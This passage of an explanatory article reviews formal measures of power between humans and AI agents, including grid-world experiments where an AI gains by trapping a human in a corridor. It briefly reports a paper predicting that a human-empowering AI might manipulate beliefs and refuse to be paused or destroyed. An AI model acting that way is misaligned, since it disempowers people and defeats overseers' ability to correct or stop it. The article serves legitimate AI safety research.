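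Suppose the seller had been asking $19,000. If we hold her strategy fixed at that price, the bet lowers the buyer's maximum gain from $1,000 to zero, but if she responds to the bet, his gain rises to $4,000.

One could repair the definition by treating the bet as a move that the seller observes before she names her price. Her strategy would then be a plan for both situations, say $19,000 if the buyer hasn't bound himself and $16,000 if he has. If this plan is held fixed, the buyer's POWER is already $4,000 before he places the bet. But in the current definition, the players act without seeing each other's moves. Stavrianos and Turner planned to extend it to games with several stages, which would allow such a plan.

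Even then, the buyer's POWER would depend on the seller's plan. If she has decided to ask $19,000 whatever he does, he can't gain more than $1,000. Schelling adds that the seller may commit first, or pay the third party to release the buyer from his bet. If both sides bind themselves to incompatible prices, there is no sale. Turner called these questions intriguing but outside the scope of the work, which was about competition for resources.

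*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* includes commitments in its model. An AI system's earlier promises limit the actions open to it, and situations with different promises are different states. People plan as if the AI will take the worst action its promises still allow. The measure then scores their chances of reaching their goals under the policy the AI actually follows.

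The paper assumes people are this suspicious, without claiming that they really are, because the assumption gives an AI that is trying to empower them a reason to make promises, such as labelling its buttons and sticking to the labels. A person who knows what a button does can safely plan to press it, so this kind of commitment gives the other party more power, whereas the buyer's bet takes money from the seller.

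### Players who partly agree

Most people are neither perfect allies nor perfect opponents. Stavrianos and Turner suspected that when all players have identical rewards, their total POWER equals the total they would have if each player got as much help as possible from the others. If so, constant-sum games would be at one end of a scale and common-payoff games at the other.

Without a further condition on their strategies, players who share a goal can each have less than the maximum POWER. Suppose two colleagues who want exactly the same thing must use the same software. They each get 1 if both use the good program, 0.5 if both use the bad one, and 0 if they choose differently. If both use the bad one, neither can gain by switching alone, so they are in equilibrium, and each has a POWER of 0.5 instead of the 1 they would have if both used the good one.

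In a follow-up, *Game-theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility* (2021), Stavrianos looked for a number that would measure how well the players' goals agree in any game, and hoped to connect it to power scarcity. After trying the sum of the players' payoffs and the covariance between them, he settled on this candidate:

α = the highest total payoff the players can reach together − the sum of each player's own highest payoff

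If one outcome is best for everybody, α is zero. Otherwise it is negative and measures how far the players' total payoff falls short of what it would be if everyone received their highest payoff at once. In matching pennies, the total payoff is always 0 and each of the two players has a highest payoff of 1, so α is 0 − 2 = −2.

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets nothing. Then α is 4 − 6 = −2 again. Stavrianos called the match a coincidence due to the arbitrary size of the payoffs. The territorial dispute also scores −2 with the payoffs above. Doubling the payoffs in any of these games would double its α, although the players would have the same reasons to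 cooperate or fight. α also adds different players' payoffs together, which assumes that they share a scale.

Stavrianos also noted that adding an implausible but hugely beneficial outcome, such as winning the lottery, can change α drastically. The value of α depends only on which outcomes are possible, not on which strategies the players use.

This makes a direct link to POWER difficult, even if we consider only equilibria.

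| Game and equilibrium | α | Sum of players' highest payoffs | Total POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies, both randomise | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, both defect | −2 | 6 | 2 |
| Territorial dispute, one mobilises | −2 | 6 | 4 |
| Territorial dispute, both randomise | −2 | 6 | 3 |

Total POWER is 2 to 4 less than the sum of the highest payoffs, depending on the row, although α is the same in every row. In the territorial dispute, the shortfall differs even between two equilibria of the same game. Stavrianos didn't claim to have found the right measure, and his closing list of open questions includes "how the heck does this all connect back to POWER-scarcity?"

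## Experiments with a human and a faster-learning AI on small grids

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, avoid the ambiguity of games with several equilibria by having the players learn one after the other. The human learns first, before the AI has had any training. The AI then learns to do as well as possible against the human's behavior, which no longer changes.

The post series *Experiments in instrumental convergence* examines whether AIs that learn faster than people will compete with them by default. The "human" and the "AI" are two points on a small grid, and both get their policies from value iteration. The experiments are from 2022 and use no language models.

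The order in which the agents learn represents a difference in speed. People learn so much faster than evolution works that nature seems to stand still for them. Harris and Suo expect people to seem still to a powerful AI in the same way, because it will learn so much faster than they do.

### One agent learns, then the other

The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a pair of reward functions, one for the human and one for the AI, from a joint distribution.
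2. Find the human's best policy for her reward function while the AI moves at random.
3. Freeze the human's policy.
4. Find the AI's best policy for its own reward function against the frozen policy.
5. Let both agents follow these policies, and work out the value each can expect from every state.

Repeating this for many pairs and averaging the results gives each agent's POWER in each state:

human's POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V_H(s) − R_H(s)]

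AI's POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V_A(s) − R_A(s)]

R_H and R_A are the reward functions of the human and the AI, and E is the average over the sampled pairs. V_H(s) and V_A(s) are the values the human and the AI get from state s when the human follows her frozen policy and the AI follows its trained one. A state now includes the positions of both agents.

In the main text of the posts, the human's formula subtracts the AI's reward, R_A(s), but the technical appendix subtracts the human's own, R_H(s). The appendix must be right, because the subtraction is meant to remove the reward the human gets just for starting in state s. The slip doesn't affect the published scores, because both agents' rewards average 1/2 in every state. If the AI's rewards ran from 0 to 10 instead, subtracting them would lower every human score by 0.5 at γ = 0.9.

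The two formulas look alike but measure different things. The AI's policy is a best response to the human's, so its score is ordinary POWER with the other player's strategy held fixed. The human's policy was the best one while the AI moved at random, but it usually isn't once the AI has learned. Her score is therefore a policy-relative POWER, which measures how well she does if she keeps her old policy. A human with a better policy could score higher from the same position.

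### Two correlations

Harris and Suo use two correlation coefficients, which range from −1 to 1, to describe the relationship between the agents. The first, β, is the correlation between the agents' rewards. It is 1 if the agents always have the same reward function and 0 if their reward functions are independent.

The second, α, is the correlation between the agents' POWERs across all the states. (It is unrelated to the α that Stavrianos proposed for games.) α is positive if the AI tends to have more POWER in the states where the human has more, and negative if it tends to have less in those states. Harris and Suo call the agents *instrumentally misaligned* when α is negative.

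Harris explained the difference between α and β with the example of a human and an AI building a house. β measures how much they agree about which house they want. If both want a swimming pool, they will both have high POWER once there is a big hole in the back garden. Such shared preferences over the intermediate stages raise α.

Harris and Suo warn that β is too crude for real-world use. Suppose the human assigns a hundred states rewards of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The AI assigns the same rewards, except that it gives 1.01 to the state the human likes least. The correlation between the two sets of rewards is 0.94, yet the AI will go straight to the human's worst state.

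α has a different limitation. A correlation ignores the size of the differences, so α would be the same if the human's POWER varied by half a point across the grid or by a thousandth of a point. It also gives every state equal weight, including states the agents would rarely visit.

### Nine cells and 81 joint states

The first two-agent experiment used the three-by-three grid from the single-agent work. Each agent can be in any of the nine cells, so there are 81 joint states. The agents can pass through each other and share a cell. Each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for every joint state.

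When the two agents have identical goals, the human's POWER is higher when she or the AI is in the centre. The AI's position matters more than her own. Her POWER is 0.9139 when she is in the centre and the AI is in a corner, but 0.9206 when she is in the top-left corner and the AI is in the centre. Harris and Suo attribute this to trust, since the AI can look after her interests better than she can. In the model, the AI has this advantage because it knows what she will do, while she acts as if its moves were random.

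When the human and the AI have identical goals, α is exactly 1. This follows from the set-up rather than the experiments, because two agents that receive the same reward at every step must have the same POWER in every state.

When the goals are independent, the human still does best in the centre, but her POWER is now lower when the AI has more options. Her POWER is highest when she is in the centre and the AI is in a corner, lower when both are in the centre, and lower still when she is in a corner. The AI also does best in the centre, but the human's position hardly affects its POWER. Harris and Suo think this is because the AI can exploit her fixed policy almost perfectly. Across the 81 states, α is about −0.5.

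Harris and Suo call this result *instrumental misalignment by default*. Positions that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other, even though their goals are unrelated. They found it remarkable that this happened without any physical interaction.

A smaller example, which isn't in the posts, shows how this can happen. Suppose the human chooses between two rooms, and the AI has either one room or two available. Each combination of the human's room and the AI's room has its own random reward for each agent. Both agents care only about the next step, so each agent's POWER is the reward it can expect on that step.

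If the AI has only one room, the human picks the better of two random rewards, which has an expected value of 2/3. If the AI has two rooms, each of her choices leads to one of two rewards, and she expects the AI to pick at random, so the best she can do is choose the room with the higher average. Averages of two random numbers tend to lie closer to 1/2 than single random numbers do, so the larger of two such averages has an expected value of only 0.617.

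When the goals are independent, the trained AI's choice is unrelated to the human's rewards, so she gets 0.617. When the goals are identical, the AI picks whichever of its rooms is better for both, and she gets 0.783.

| Rooms open to the AI | Human, identical goals | Human, independent goals | AI, independent goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| Two | 0.783 | 0.617 | 0.667 |

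The last two columns move in opposite directions, as they do on the grid. But the human would also get 0.617 if the AI were untrained and moved at random. She gets less because she can't tell which room the AI will pick, and the AI's pursuit of its own goal doesn't further reduce what she gets.

The same arithmetic for the whole three-by-three grid, with agents who look only one step ahead, gives an α of about −0.6 and puts the human's three positions in the order Harris and Suo observed. So an α close to the one they measured can arise without either agent gaining from the other's loss. This doesn't rule out real competition between agents who look further ahead, but a negative α alone isn't evidence of it.

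The result also depends on what "independent goals" means here. Harris and Suo explain in a footnote that the agents interact indirectly, because rewards are assigned to pairs of positions. When the AI moves to another cell, the human faces a completely new set of rewards. Each agent's reward therefore depends on the other's position as much as on its own.

If each agent's reward instead depended only on its own cell, and the agents could pass through each other, neither could affect the other. The correlation between their POWERs would then be exactly 0, because the 81 states combine every position of the human with every position of the AI. Two people with unrelated hobbies in different cities are more like this case than like the experiment. But people and AI systems that share a power grid or a budget do affect what the others can get, and rewards on joint positions are a crude way to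 model that.

### How much agreement is enough

Harris and Suo also tried values of β between 0 and 1, drawing identical reward functions with probability β and independent ones otherwise. As β increased, α rose smoothly from about −0.5 to 1, crossing zero at a β of about 0.2. They concluded that the human has to make a real effort to give the AI goals like her own before the misalignment disappears. They also suggested that the correlation needed could be evidence of how difficult the alignment problem is as a whole.

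In this experiment, a β of 0.2 means that the AI has a one-in-five chance of having exactly the human's goals and otherwise has unrelated ones, not that it shares a fifth of her values. A state's POWER is therefore a weighted average of its scores when the goals are identical and when they are unrelated, as Turner pointed out. In the example with the rooms, the human's score when the AI has two rooms is 0.617 + 0.167β, so she benefits from the AI having the second room if β is above 0.3.

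Harris and Suo say that the shape of the curve depends strongly on this way of mixing goals. An AI that shares most of the human's goals but gets one important thing wrong could have the same β but affect her very differently. The figure of 0.2 therefore can't be applied to a real system.

### A larger maze, and agents that block each other

The third post moves the agents to a maze on a seven-by-seven grid with 31 open cells, which gives 31 × 31 = 961 joint states. In every experiment, the agents have independent goals and the same discount rate, either 0.1 or 0.99.

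Harris and Suo first let the agents pass through each other again. At γ = 0.1, the human's POWER is highest at junctions, especially when the AI is at a dead end. In two states where she is in the same cell, her POWER is 0.680 when the AI is in a corridor and 0.653 when it is at a junction.

Most of this difference arises because the AI has three choices in a corridor and four at a three-way junction. By the arithmetic from the rooms, a human who has four choices and looks only one step ahead has a POWER of 0.673 with the AI in the corridor and 0.649 with the AI at the junction. Both figures are close to the measured ones.

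Harris and Suo then added a *no-overlap rule*, which prevents the agents from occupying the same cell and leaves 31 × 30 = 930 joint states. An agent in a corridor now blocks it, and an agent at a junction blocks every route through that junction. The effect on α depends on how far-sighted the agents are.

| Discount rate | α when agents can pass through each other | α under the no-overlap rule |
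|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

For short-sighted agents, the rule reduces the misalignment. In the pair of states above, the AI in the corridor is right next to the human and now stops her from moving left. Her POWER there drops from 0.680 to 0.640, while her POWER with the AI at the junction hardly changes, at 0.651, so she now has more POWER when the AI is at the junction. Being adjacent also lowers the AI's POWER, so the two scores move together in those states, which raises α towards zero.

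Harris and Suo say that the agents "collaborate" to avoid each other, which is a stronger claim than the scores support. Two strangers in a narrow passage both have fewer options than they would in an open square, even if they haven't agreed on anything.

### The corridor

For far-sighted agents, the no-overlap rule makes the misalignment worse. The maps of POWER show this in a dead-end corridor in the upper right of the maze, where the AI can trap the human inside by standing at the entrance.

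The AI's POWER is highest when the human is in one of two cells in this corridor and the AI is close enough to shut her in. The human's POWER is much lower in exactly these states. In Harris and Suo's example, the AI is still two steps from being able to block the exit.

An AI with unrelated goals would gain from trapping the human, probably because its rewards, like hers, depend on both of their positions. If it can decide whether she leaves the corridor, it has more joint positions in which to settle for the long run. The AI doesn't need to want the human to suffer, and for some of its goals it would do better to let her go.

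Standing at the mouth of the corridor also limits the AI's own options, because it has to stay there to keep the human in. Harris brought up this example when a commenter asked about negotiators who deliberately give up some of their own options. He said the AI in this maze prefers keeping its own options to restricting the human's, but values *being able* to restrict them. This explains why its POWER is highest shortly before it reaches the blocking position.

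The AI only partly resembles Schelling's house buyer. Unlike the seller, the human in the maze has a frozen policy, so she can't change her plans in response to a threat, and the AI can gain only by physically blocking her.

Harris and Suo were also surprised to see the AI's advantage from the corridor appear fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9. They describe this as the AI becoming far-sighted enough to "realize" what the blocking position is worth, but they call the observation anecdotal and don't show the data. The scores can't jump, because a tiny change in γ alters the best policies for only a tiny share of the sampled goals. They must have seen a steep rise, or one that became visible on a coloured map at some point. Both agents also became more far-sighted together, so the change can't be attributed to the AI's foresight alone.

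The corridor result is the best evidence in the series of a real conflict between the AI and the human. The AI can physically take away the human's options, and the states where it can do so are the best ones for it and bad ones for her. But this result comes from one corridor in one maze, with rewards that make each agent care about the other's position.

### How far "by default" reaches

The name "misalignment by default" suggests that two agents will end up at odds unless someone intervenes. In these experiments the starting conditions already favour that outcome, above all because the AI learns against a human who has finished learning, which Harris and Suo say makes the AI strictly dominant. The experiments can't show whether an AI would gain such a position over people, because they give it that position from the start.

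The human's policy matters at least as much. She can see where the AI is, but her policy treats it as moving at random. In the example with the rooms, this accounts for the entire drop in her score. If she could learn once more after the AI had been trained, she would know which room it was going to pick and could choose the better of two known rewards. Her score would then rise from 0.617 to 0.667, the same as when the AI has only one room. The AI might adapt again, but people who notice a machine behaving differently will usually change their own behaviour too.

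A commenter on the second post made the related objection that AI would probably learn much faster than people in the long term, but might not in the short term. Harris agreed, and said that the set-up is a useful model of the limiting case but not of the transition towards it. This concession is substantial because during a transition people can still correct a system, switch it off or build a different one.

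Another commenter asked how the definition would apply to chess or Go. A player with pieces in the centre of the board seems to have a kind of power, but it comes from being able to answer whatever the opponent does, and both players have only one goal, to win. Harris replied that the definition isn't very useful for this case. It could represent a human playing against a superintelligent AI, but not two roughly equal opponents. He suspected that if one player made random legal moves and the other had a suitable range of goals about material, the positions with high POWER would often be those where the pieces have many moves.

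The experiments also leave out uncertainty about the other agent. One reader imagined a human and an AI who want exactly the same house but can't see into each other's minds. Each might think the house could go wrong without it, so each would protect itself and gather resources, and they might end up fighting over those resources. Harris called this another weakness of the model. The AI knows everything relevant about the human's policy, and the human never considers that the AI exists, so neither has any reason to be suspicious. The finding that identical goals give an α of 1 therefore doesn't show that two well-meaning agents would avoid conflict if they didn't trust each other.

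A positive α doesn't rule out competition either. In Harris and Suo's example, two friends playing the building game Minecraft benefit from each other's structures but can't both mine the same block of gold. Their POWERs might be positively correlated across the whole game, even though they compete in some situations.

Harris and Suo also used only rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1. They point out that real rewards are sparser, with a few outcomes often worth far more than all the rest. This could change the results in either direction. Two agents that each care about one rare outcome might never get in each other's way, or they might compete intensely if both care about the same one.

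The AI's behaviour before its training also matters. In all the published two-agent results, the AI moves at random while the human learns. In early tests where it moved in a fixed pattern instead, the human was less robust once the AI had learned to exploit her, presumably because she had formed habits that suited only that pattern.

Harris and Suo ran hundreds of experiments but had room to describe only a handful. They say their conclusions rest on anecdotal examples rather than a systematic investigation, though they think they have shown that several interesting effects can occur. They expect misalignment by default to be fairly robust, but add that they could be wrong and that this would be good news.

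The experiments do support the narrower claim that an agent whose goals are unrelated to another's can still be better off in positions that leave the other worse off, and that a rule as simple as not letting two agents occupy the same place can strengthen this effect. How often this happens outside a grid depends on how much the agents' goals involve the same things and whether the weaker agent can adapt, and the experiments varied neither.

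### POWERplay and later work

Gladstone AI released the software behind the experiments, *POWERplay*, so that others could test such questions themselves. It estimates POWER for one or two agents in models that the user designs. It can also reproduce any figure from the series, and it comes with finished examples. Its developers hoped that a graduate student with some Python experience could start reproducing the results within an hour and have new ones within a week.

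As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication or a direct extension of the two-agent experiments. A systematic test would not be hard to design, and could check whether α stays negative when the human learns again after the AI, or when each agent's rewards depend only on its own position.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) later used a similar arrangement for the opposite purpose. Its robot also plans using a given model of human behaviour that doesn't depend on the robot's policy. People can still react to the robot's past actions, because those actions change the state of the world. The robot's objective is to steer towards states in which people have more power over the long term, whatever their goals turn out to be, rather than to pursue a randomly drawn goal.

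*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* tested an objective of this kind in its own grid world. It concludes that such an AI would not disempower people, which is true by definition because the AI tries to increase their power. It also predicts that the AI might behave in less welcome ways, such as manipulating what people believe or sometimes refusing to let them pause or destroy it.

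## Comparing the power of different players

In the grid experiments, Harris and Suo drew both players' rewards from the range 0 to 1, so the human's POWER and the AI's POWER had a common scale. The definition of POWER doesn't require a shared range. Without one, or some similar choice, the claim that an AI has more power than a person has no clear meaning, even if both scores are correct.

Suppose a person and an AI system each have a POWER of 0.6, and an engineer multiplies the AI's reward functions by ten. The AI's POWER rises to 6, but the best future for each goal stays the same, so the AI behaves as before and can't do anything new.

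Utility functions in economics also have no fixed zero or unit. An agent's choices show which outcomes it prefers and how strongly it prefers them relative to each other, but they don't determine the scale, just as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Some comparisons within one player don't depend on the scale. If unlocking the kitchen raises the AI's score by twice as much as unlocking the workshop on one scale, it does so on every scale. Comparisons between players need an additional assumption that links their scales.

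### Linking the scales

One option is to rescale each reward function so that its worst state gets 0 and its best state gets 1. This rules out the engineer's trick. It also assumes that the best state counts for as much under the person's goals as under the AI's, however different those goals are.

The result also depends on which states the model includes. Suppose the rewards under each of the person's goals already range from 0 to 1, and her POWER is 0.6. The modeller then adds a state of terrible pain that she can easily avoid, with a reward of −9 under every goal. To fit the rewards back into the range from 0 to 1, the modeller adds 9 to each and divides by 10, which raises her POWER to 0.96. Her score rises even though she has no new abilities, because the rewards in her ordinary life are now high compared with the reward for the pain.

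The modeller can also score both players on the same list of goals, such as "the room is warm" or "the letter has arrived". Changing the scale then affects both scores equally, so it can't reverse their order. The modeller has to test the players separately, asking how well the person could do given the AI's usual behaviour, and then how well the AI could do given the person's. If both pursued the same goal at once, they would always tie, as they did on the grid.

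This option assumes the list of goals is fair to both. Suppose the person can achieve 90% of household goals and 30% of online goals, and the AI can achieve 30% of household goals and 90% of online goals. If online goals make up a share w of the list and household goals make up the rest, the person scores 0.9 − 0.6w and the AI scores 0.3 + 0.6w. The person has more power if most of the goals are household goals, and the AI has more if most are online goals. Some important human goals, such as having enough to eat, have no obvious counterpart for an AI.

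A modeller can also avoid degrees of reward by counting a goal as either reached or not. The score is then a probability, and a 70% chance of success is the same number for a person and a machine. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) considers a measure of this kind, which is the highest probability the agent can give an *event* (a set of possible outcomes), averaged over all events.

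A player who can choose freely among k outcomes can bring about every event that contains at least one of them, which is a share 1 − (1/2)^k of all events. This share is the player's score, and it is 0.5 with one outcome, 0.75 with two and 0.999 with ten. Players with ten and a thousand outcomes to choose from therefore look almost equally powerful.

The paper also describes a choice between two positions that no single number ranks correctly for every goal. In one position, the agent can rule out one of ten possible outcomes, and chance then picks one of the other nine with equal probability. In the other, the agent can make one of the ten outcomes three times as likely as each of the rest. These positions could belong to different players, with a person holding the veto and an AI able to promote an outcome.

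| Goal | Person with the veto | AI that can promote an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Only one outcome will do | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Any six outcomes will do | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Any outcome but one will do | 1 | 0.92 |
| Average over all events | 0.555 | 0.583 |

The AI scores higher on average because most events contain about half of the outcomes. But the veto is better for a player who mainly wants to avoid disaster. A probability scale removes the arbitrary unit, but the modeller still has to decide how many demanding and undemanding goals to include.

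### Both scores can rise while the gap widens

Suppose the person and the AI agree on a scale and a list of goals, and each has a POWER of 0.60. New equipment then raises the person's score to 0.70 and the AI's to 0.95. The person's *absolute* power has increased, since she can achieve more than before, but her *comparative* power has fallen, because she was level with the AI and is now 0.25 behind.

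Which of these changes matters depends on what she is trying to do. If she wants to grow vegetables, the AI's gain doesn't hurt her. If she and the AI want the same house at an auction, the one who can bid more gets it, and she was better off when they were equal. The result that one player's gain in power is eventually another's loss applies only to constant-sum games, so it doesn't apply to growing vegetables.

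The gap also doesn't show whether the AI can harm her. In one version of the story, the new equipment is a workshop that only the AI can use, and the AI shares some of what it makes. In another, the equipment is a switch that controls every door in the building, and the AI currently leaves her doors open.

| | Before | AI gets a workshop | AI gets the door switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's POWER | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
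| AI's POWER | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Person's POWER if the AI did its worst | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The first two rows are the same after either change because POWER holds the AI's policy fixed, and under its present policy the AI doesn't touch the switch. Only the last row shows the danger. Having more power than another player doesn't protect against that player either. An anaesthetist can kill a wealthy patient during an operation, even though she may be able to achieve far more in life than he can.

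### How much one player can cost another

Li and Dennis measure this kind of threat directly. Their *1-step adversarial power* is the amount by which one player could lower another's reward by changing a single action:

power of j over i = i's expected total reward if everyone keeps to their policies − the lowest total i could expect if j changed its next action and then returned to its policy

The formula uses only i's rewards, so we can compare several players' power over i without linking their reward scales. If the AI could reduce i's reward by 5 and a neighbour could reduce it by 2, the AI has more power over i. But to compare the AI's power over i with i's power over the AI, we again have to link their scales, because the first is measured in i's units and the second in the AI's.

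The measure ignores harm that j can't avoid causing. If every action open to j lowers i's utility by 10, then j has no power over i, because j's choice makes no difference to i. The measure also ignores help that j could give but won't. A doctor who could cure a patient but never will has no power over him unless she can also make him worse. A doctor who is already doing everything possible for a patient does have power over him, because she could stop.

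Li and Dennis want each agent in a team to limit the power others have over it. They subtract this power, multiplied by a weight λ (lambda), from the reward for the team's task. In one of their small games, a player can choose a risky action that gives a reward of 3 but lets the other player reduce it to 0, or a safe action that always gives 2. The risky action is then worth 3 − 3λ, so the player should choose the safe one if λ is above 1/3.

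The penalty has to apply in every situation, including those that arise only after somebody has misbehaved. Li and Dennis give the example of workers who avoid forming an assembly line because any one of them could stop it. If the penalty applied only at the start, the workers would have no more reason to be cautious after one of them had sabotaged the others. They would form an assembly line and trust the saboteur more than before.

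The main experiments use a version of the cooking game Overcooked. One cook has onions and the other has tomatoes, and a soup needs three of the same ingredient. Each cook has a private pot, and a shared pot is closer to both. The cooks can make nine soups if one uses the shared pot and the other a private one, eight if both use their private pots, and seven if they form an assembly line. The nine-soup plan is risky because either cook could ruin a soup in the shared pot by adding the wrong ingredient, which neither can take out.

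In a second version, the ingredients are chemicals, and mixing them causes an explosion with a penalty of 100,000. Li and Dennis set λ to 0.25 in the first version and 0.0001 in the second, and compared three ways of training the cooks. One method rewards them only for the task. PRIM also subtracts the power penalty at every step. SBPR makes the other cook do something harmful with probability λ at each training step, without calculating a penalty.

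| Kitchen and training | Task reward | Power over first cook | Power over second cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup, task only | 104.9 | 217 | 204 |
| Soup, PRIM | 94.4 | 86 | 77 |
| Soup, SBPR | 94.2 | 118 | 71 |
| Explosion, task only | 104.7 | 139,950 | 242,364 |
| Explosion, PRIM | 94.2 | 138 | 132 |
| Explosion, SBPR | 105.0 | 297,351 | 78,370 |

These results are averages over five training runs. The power figures are sums of the possible damage at every step, so they can be larger than the reward for the whole game. In the soup kitchen, PRIM cut the cooks' power over each other by about 60% and reduced their reward by 10%, roughly the loss expected from switching from the nine-soup plan to the eight-soup one. PRIM also worked in the kitchen with explosions. SBPR did not, probably because harmful actions occurred in only one of 10,000 steps, which gave the cooks too few chances to learn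 from them.

Li and Dennis say they wanted a practical measure, not the most proper or general one. They leave deviations that last several steps to future work, and this omission is a serious limit when judging danger. Suppose the door switch is inside a box, and the AI must open the box to reach the switch. If the AI opened the box and then returned to its usual policy, it would close the box again. The measure therefore assigns it no power over the person, even though it could lock her in within two steps.

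When there are more than two players, Li and Dennis average the power that the others have over an agent, but they leave open how best to combine these figures. An average can hide a single dangerous player. If one of a hundred co-players could destroy everything and the rest are harmless, the average is only a hundredth of that player's power. The theory covers players with different goals, but in the experiments the cooks always share the same reward.

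### Looking beyond a single step

A measure can cover longer plans by comparing the whole course of events with and without the other player. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) does this for a person who receives messages from an AI adviser, called an oracle. It defines *oracle power* as how far the adviser can shift the person's future from what it would be without the adviser. It compares the two futures by how much discounted time the person spends in each state and what she does there.

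Suppose that without the adviser she would spend 70% of this time at work and 30% at home, and that the adviser could change the split to 40% and 60%. If we consider only where she is, the shift is 0.3. This number doesn't depend on rewards, so multiplying them by ten has no effect. But it would also be the same whether the advice saved her from exhaustion or got her fired.

The paper therefore defines *human power* separately, as the power the person keeps under the worst messages the adviser could send. It bases this on the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that a person is unfree if someone else could interfere with her at will, even if he never does. The last row of the table about the workshop and the door switch follows the same idea, since an AI that leaves every door open out of kindness still dominates a person if it could lock them all.

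*Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT*, an informal post that grew out of work on POWER, measures influence on an outcome instead. It represents a game as a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. The IMPACT of a variable is the change in the expected outcome when we learn the variable's value, given that we already know its direct causes.

The post illustrates the idea with three coin games. In the first, every player tosses a coin and the reward is the number of heads. With three players, the expected reward is 1.5. It rises to 2 if we learn that a particular player's coin came up heads and falls to 1 if it came up tails, so the IMPACT of each player's toss is +0.5 or −0.5.

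In another game, everyone wins if the number of heads is odd. Learning the result of one toss leaves the chance of winning at 1/2, so nobody's toss has any IMPACT. In the last game, a referee tosses a coin, the players all shout the result, and everyone wins if the coin lands heads. The shouts add no information once the result of the toss is known, so the referee's coin has all the IMPACT.

The post proves a scarcity result: the variances of all the IMPACTs add up to at most the variance of the outcome. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) If three players each toss a coin and the outcome is the number of heads, the IMPACT of each toss has a variance of 0.25 and the outcome has a variance of 0.75, so each player accounts for a third of the variance.

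Comparing these shares could avoid the problem of scale, though the post doesn't propose this. Multiplying a player's rewards by ten multiplies all the variances by 100 and leaves the shares unchanged. One could then say, for example, that the AI's actions account for 60% of the variance in the person's reward, while her actions account for 10% of the variance in the AI's reward.

However, such shares measure the influence players have under their current strategies, not the influence they could have. An AI that always leaves the door switch alone has no IMPACT, because its behaviour never varies. In the game that depends on whether the number of heads is odd, everybody has zero IMPACT, but a player who could see the other coins and choose the side of the last one would decide the result. The shares also don't distinguish help from harm.

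The author describes the post's results as their own unreviewed work, and only conjectures that IMPACT is a change in POWER. Turner asked how the measure relates to the *Shapley value*, a standard way to divide a group's payoff according to what each member adds. The author later suspected that IMPACT was analogous to the Shapley value and that the post could be rewritten in terms of it.

### Who people think has more power

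A measure could also try to match what people mean when they say that one person has more power than another. Okoroafor, Saxe and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse-Engineering an Intuitive Psychology of Power*, studied how people judge which of two players has more power in 30 different economic games. They tested three models in three experiments:

- *Relative expected utility* is the difference between the resources the two players can expect to get.
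- *Relative control over resources* is the difference in how much each player controls the other's resources.
- *Relative choice* is the difference in how many options each player can choose from.

A combination of relative expected utility and relative choice fitted people's judgements best. It makes sense that neither was enough alone, because they can rank the players differently. If one player automatically receives $20 and the other can choose among five boxes with $1 in each, the first has the higher expected payoff but the second has more choice.

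Control over the other player's resources was not part of the best combination, although it is the model closest to what Li and Dennis measure. It could still matter for safety, because the participants judged who has more power, not who could do the most damage. The result also doesn't solve the problem of scale, because both players in an economic game receive the same kind of resources. The single-page abstract doesn't report how much better the combination fitted than the other models.

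### Measuring people's power in bits

Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham, an independent researcher, also combine expected success and choice in the metrics they developed in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They want an AI to increase the power of a whole population, so they need to compare one person's power with another's.

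In these papers, a goal is a set of states, and a person attains it by getting the world into one of them. The later paper scores each goal by the probability that the person attains it, discounted for delay. The score, C, is always between 0 and 1. Heitzig and Potham point out that this range prevents a "utility monster", someone whose enormous utilities would outweigh everyone else's. The person's power is then

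power = log₂ of the sum, over all her possible goals, of C^ζ

where ζ (zeta) is a number above 1 that gives more weight to goals she can attain reliably. They suggest ζ = 2. The logarithm puts the result in bits, so someone who can choose freely among k goals has log₂ k bits of power. The table shows the power of a person in a world with four possible outcomes, each of which is a goal, ignoring delay.

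| Situation | Sum of C² | Power |
|---|---|---|
| She can choose any of the four outcomes | 4 | 2 bits |
| She can choose either of two outcomes | 2 | 1 bit |
| She chooses between two coin tosses, each with two different outcomes | 1 | 0 bits |
| One outcome is certain whatever she does | 1 | 0 bits |
| Chance picks one of the four whatever she does | 0.25 | −2 bits |

The formula follows from a list of requirements. One is that discounting all of a person's chances by the same factor must not change which of two situations gives her more power, which is why C has an exponent. Another is that power must add up across unrelated parts of life. If she can choose among three jobs and, independently, between two flats, she has six combinations. This gives her 2.58 bits of power, the sum of 1.58 bits for the jobs and 1 bit for the flats.

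Unlike POWER, C depends on how the person would actually behave, including her mistakes. Suppose an AI offers her a menu in which every option serves a different goal, and she is about 20 times as likely to pick the right option as any particular wrong one. With 19 options, she picks the right one 53% of the time and has 2.4 bits of power. With 100 options, her success rate falls to 17% and her power to 1.5 bits, whereas a person who never made mistakes would have 6.6 bits. An AI that maximises C should therefore offer her about 19 options.

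Mistakes also give the AI a reason to ask for confirmation before it carries out an order. For a patient person who gets one instruction in ten wrong, the earlier paper calculates that the AI should ask twice. The later paper calculates only once, because it also discounts for the time that the first round of questions takes.

### The scale moves into the list of goals

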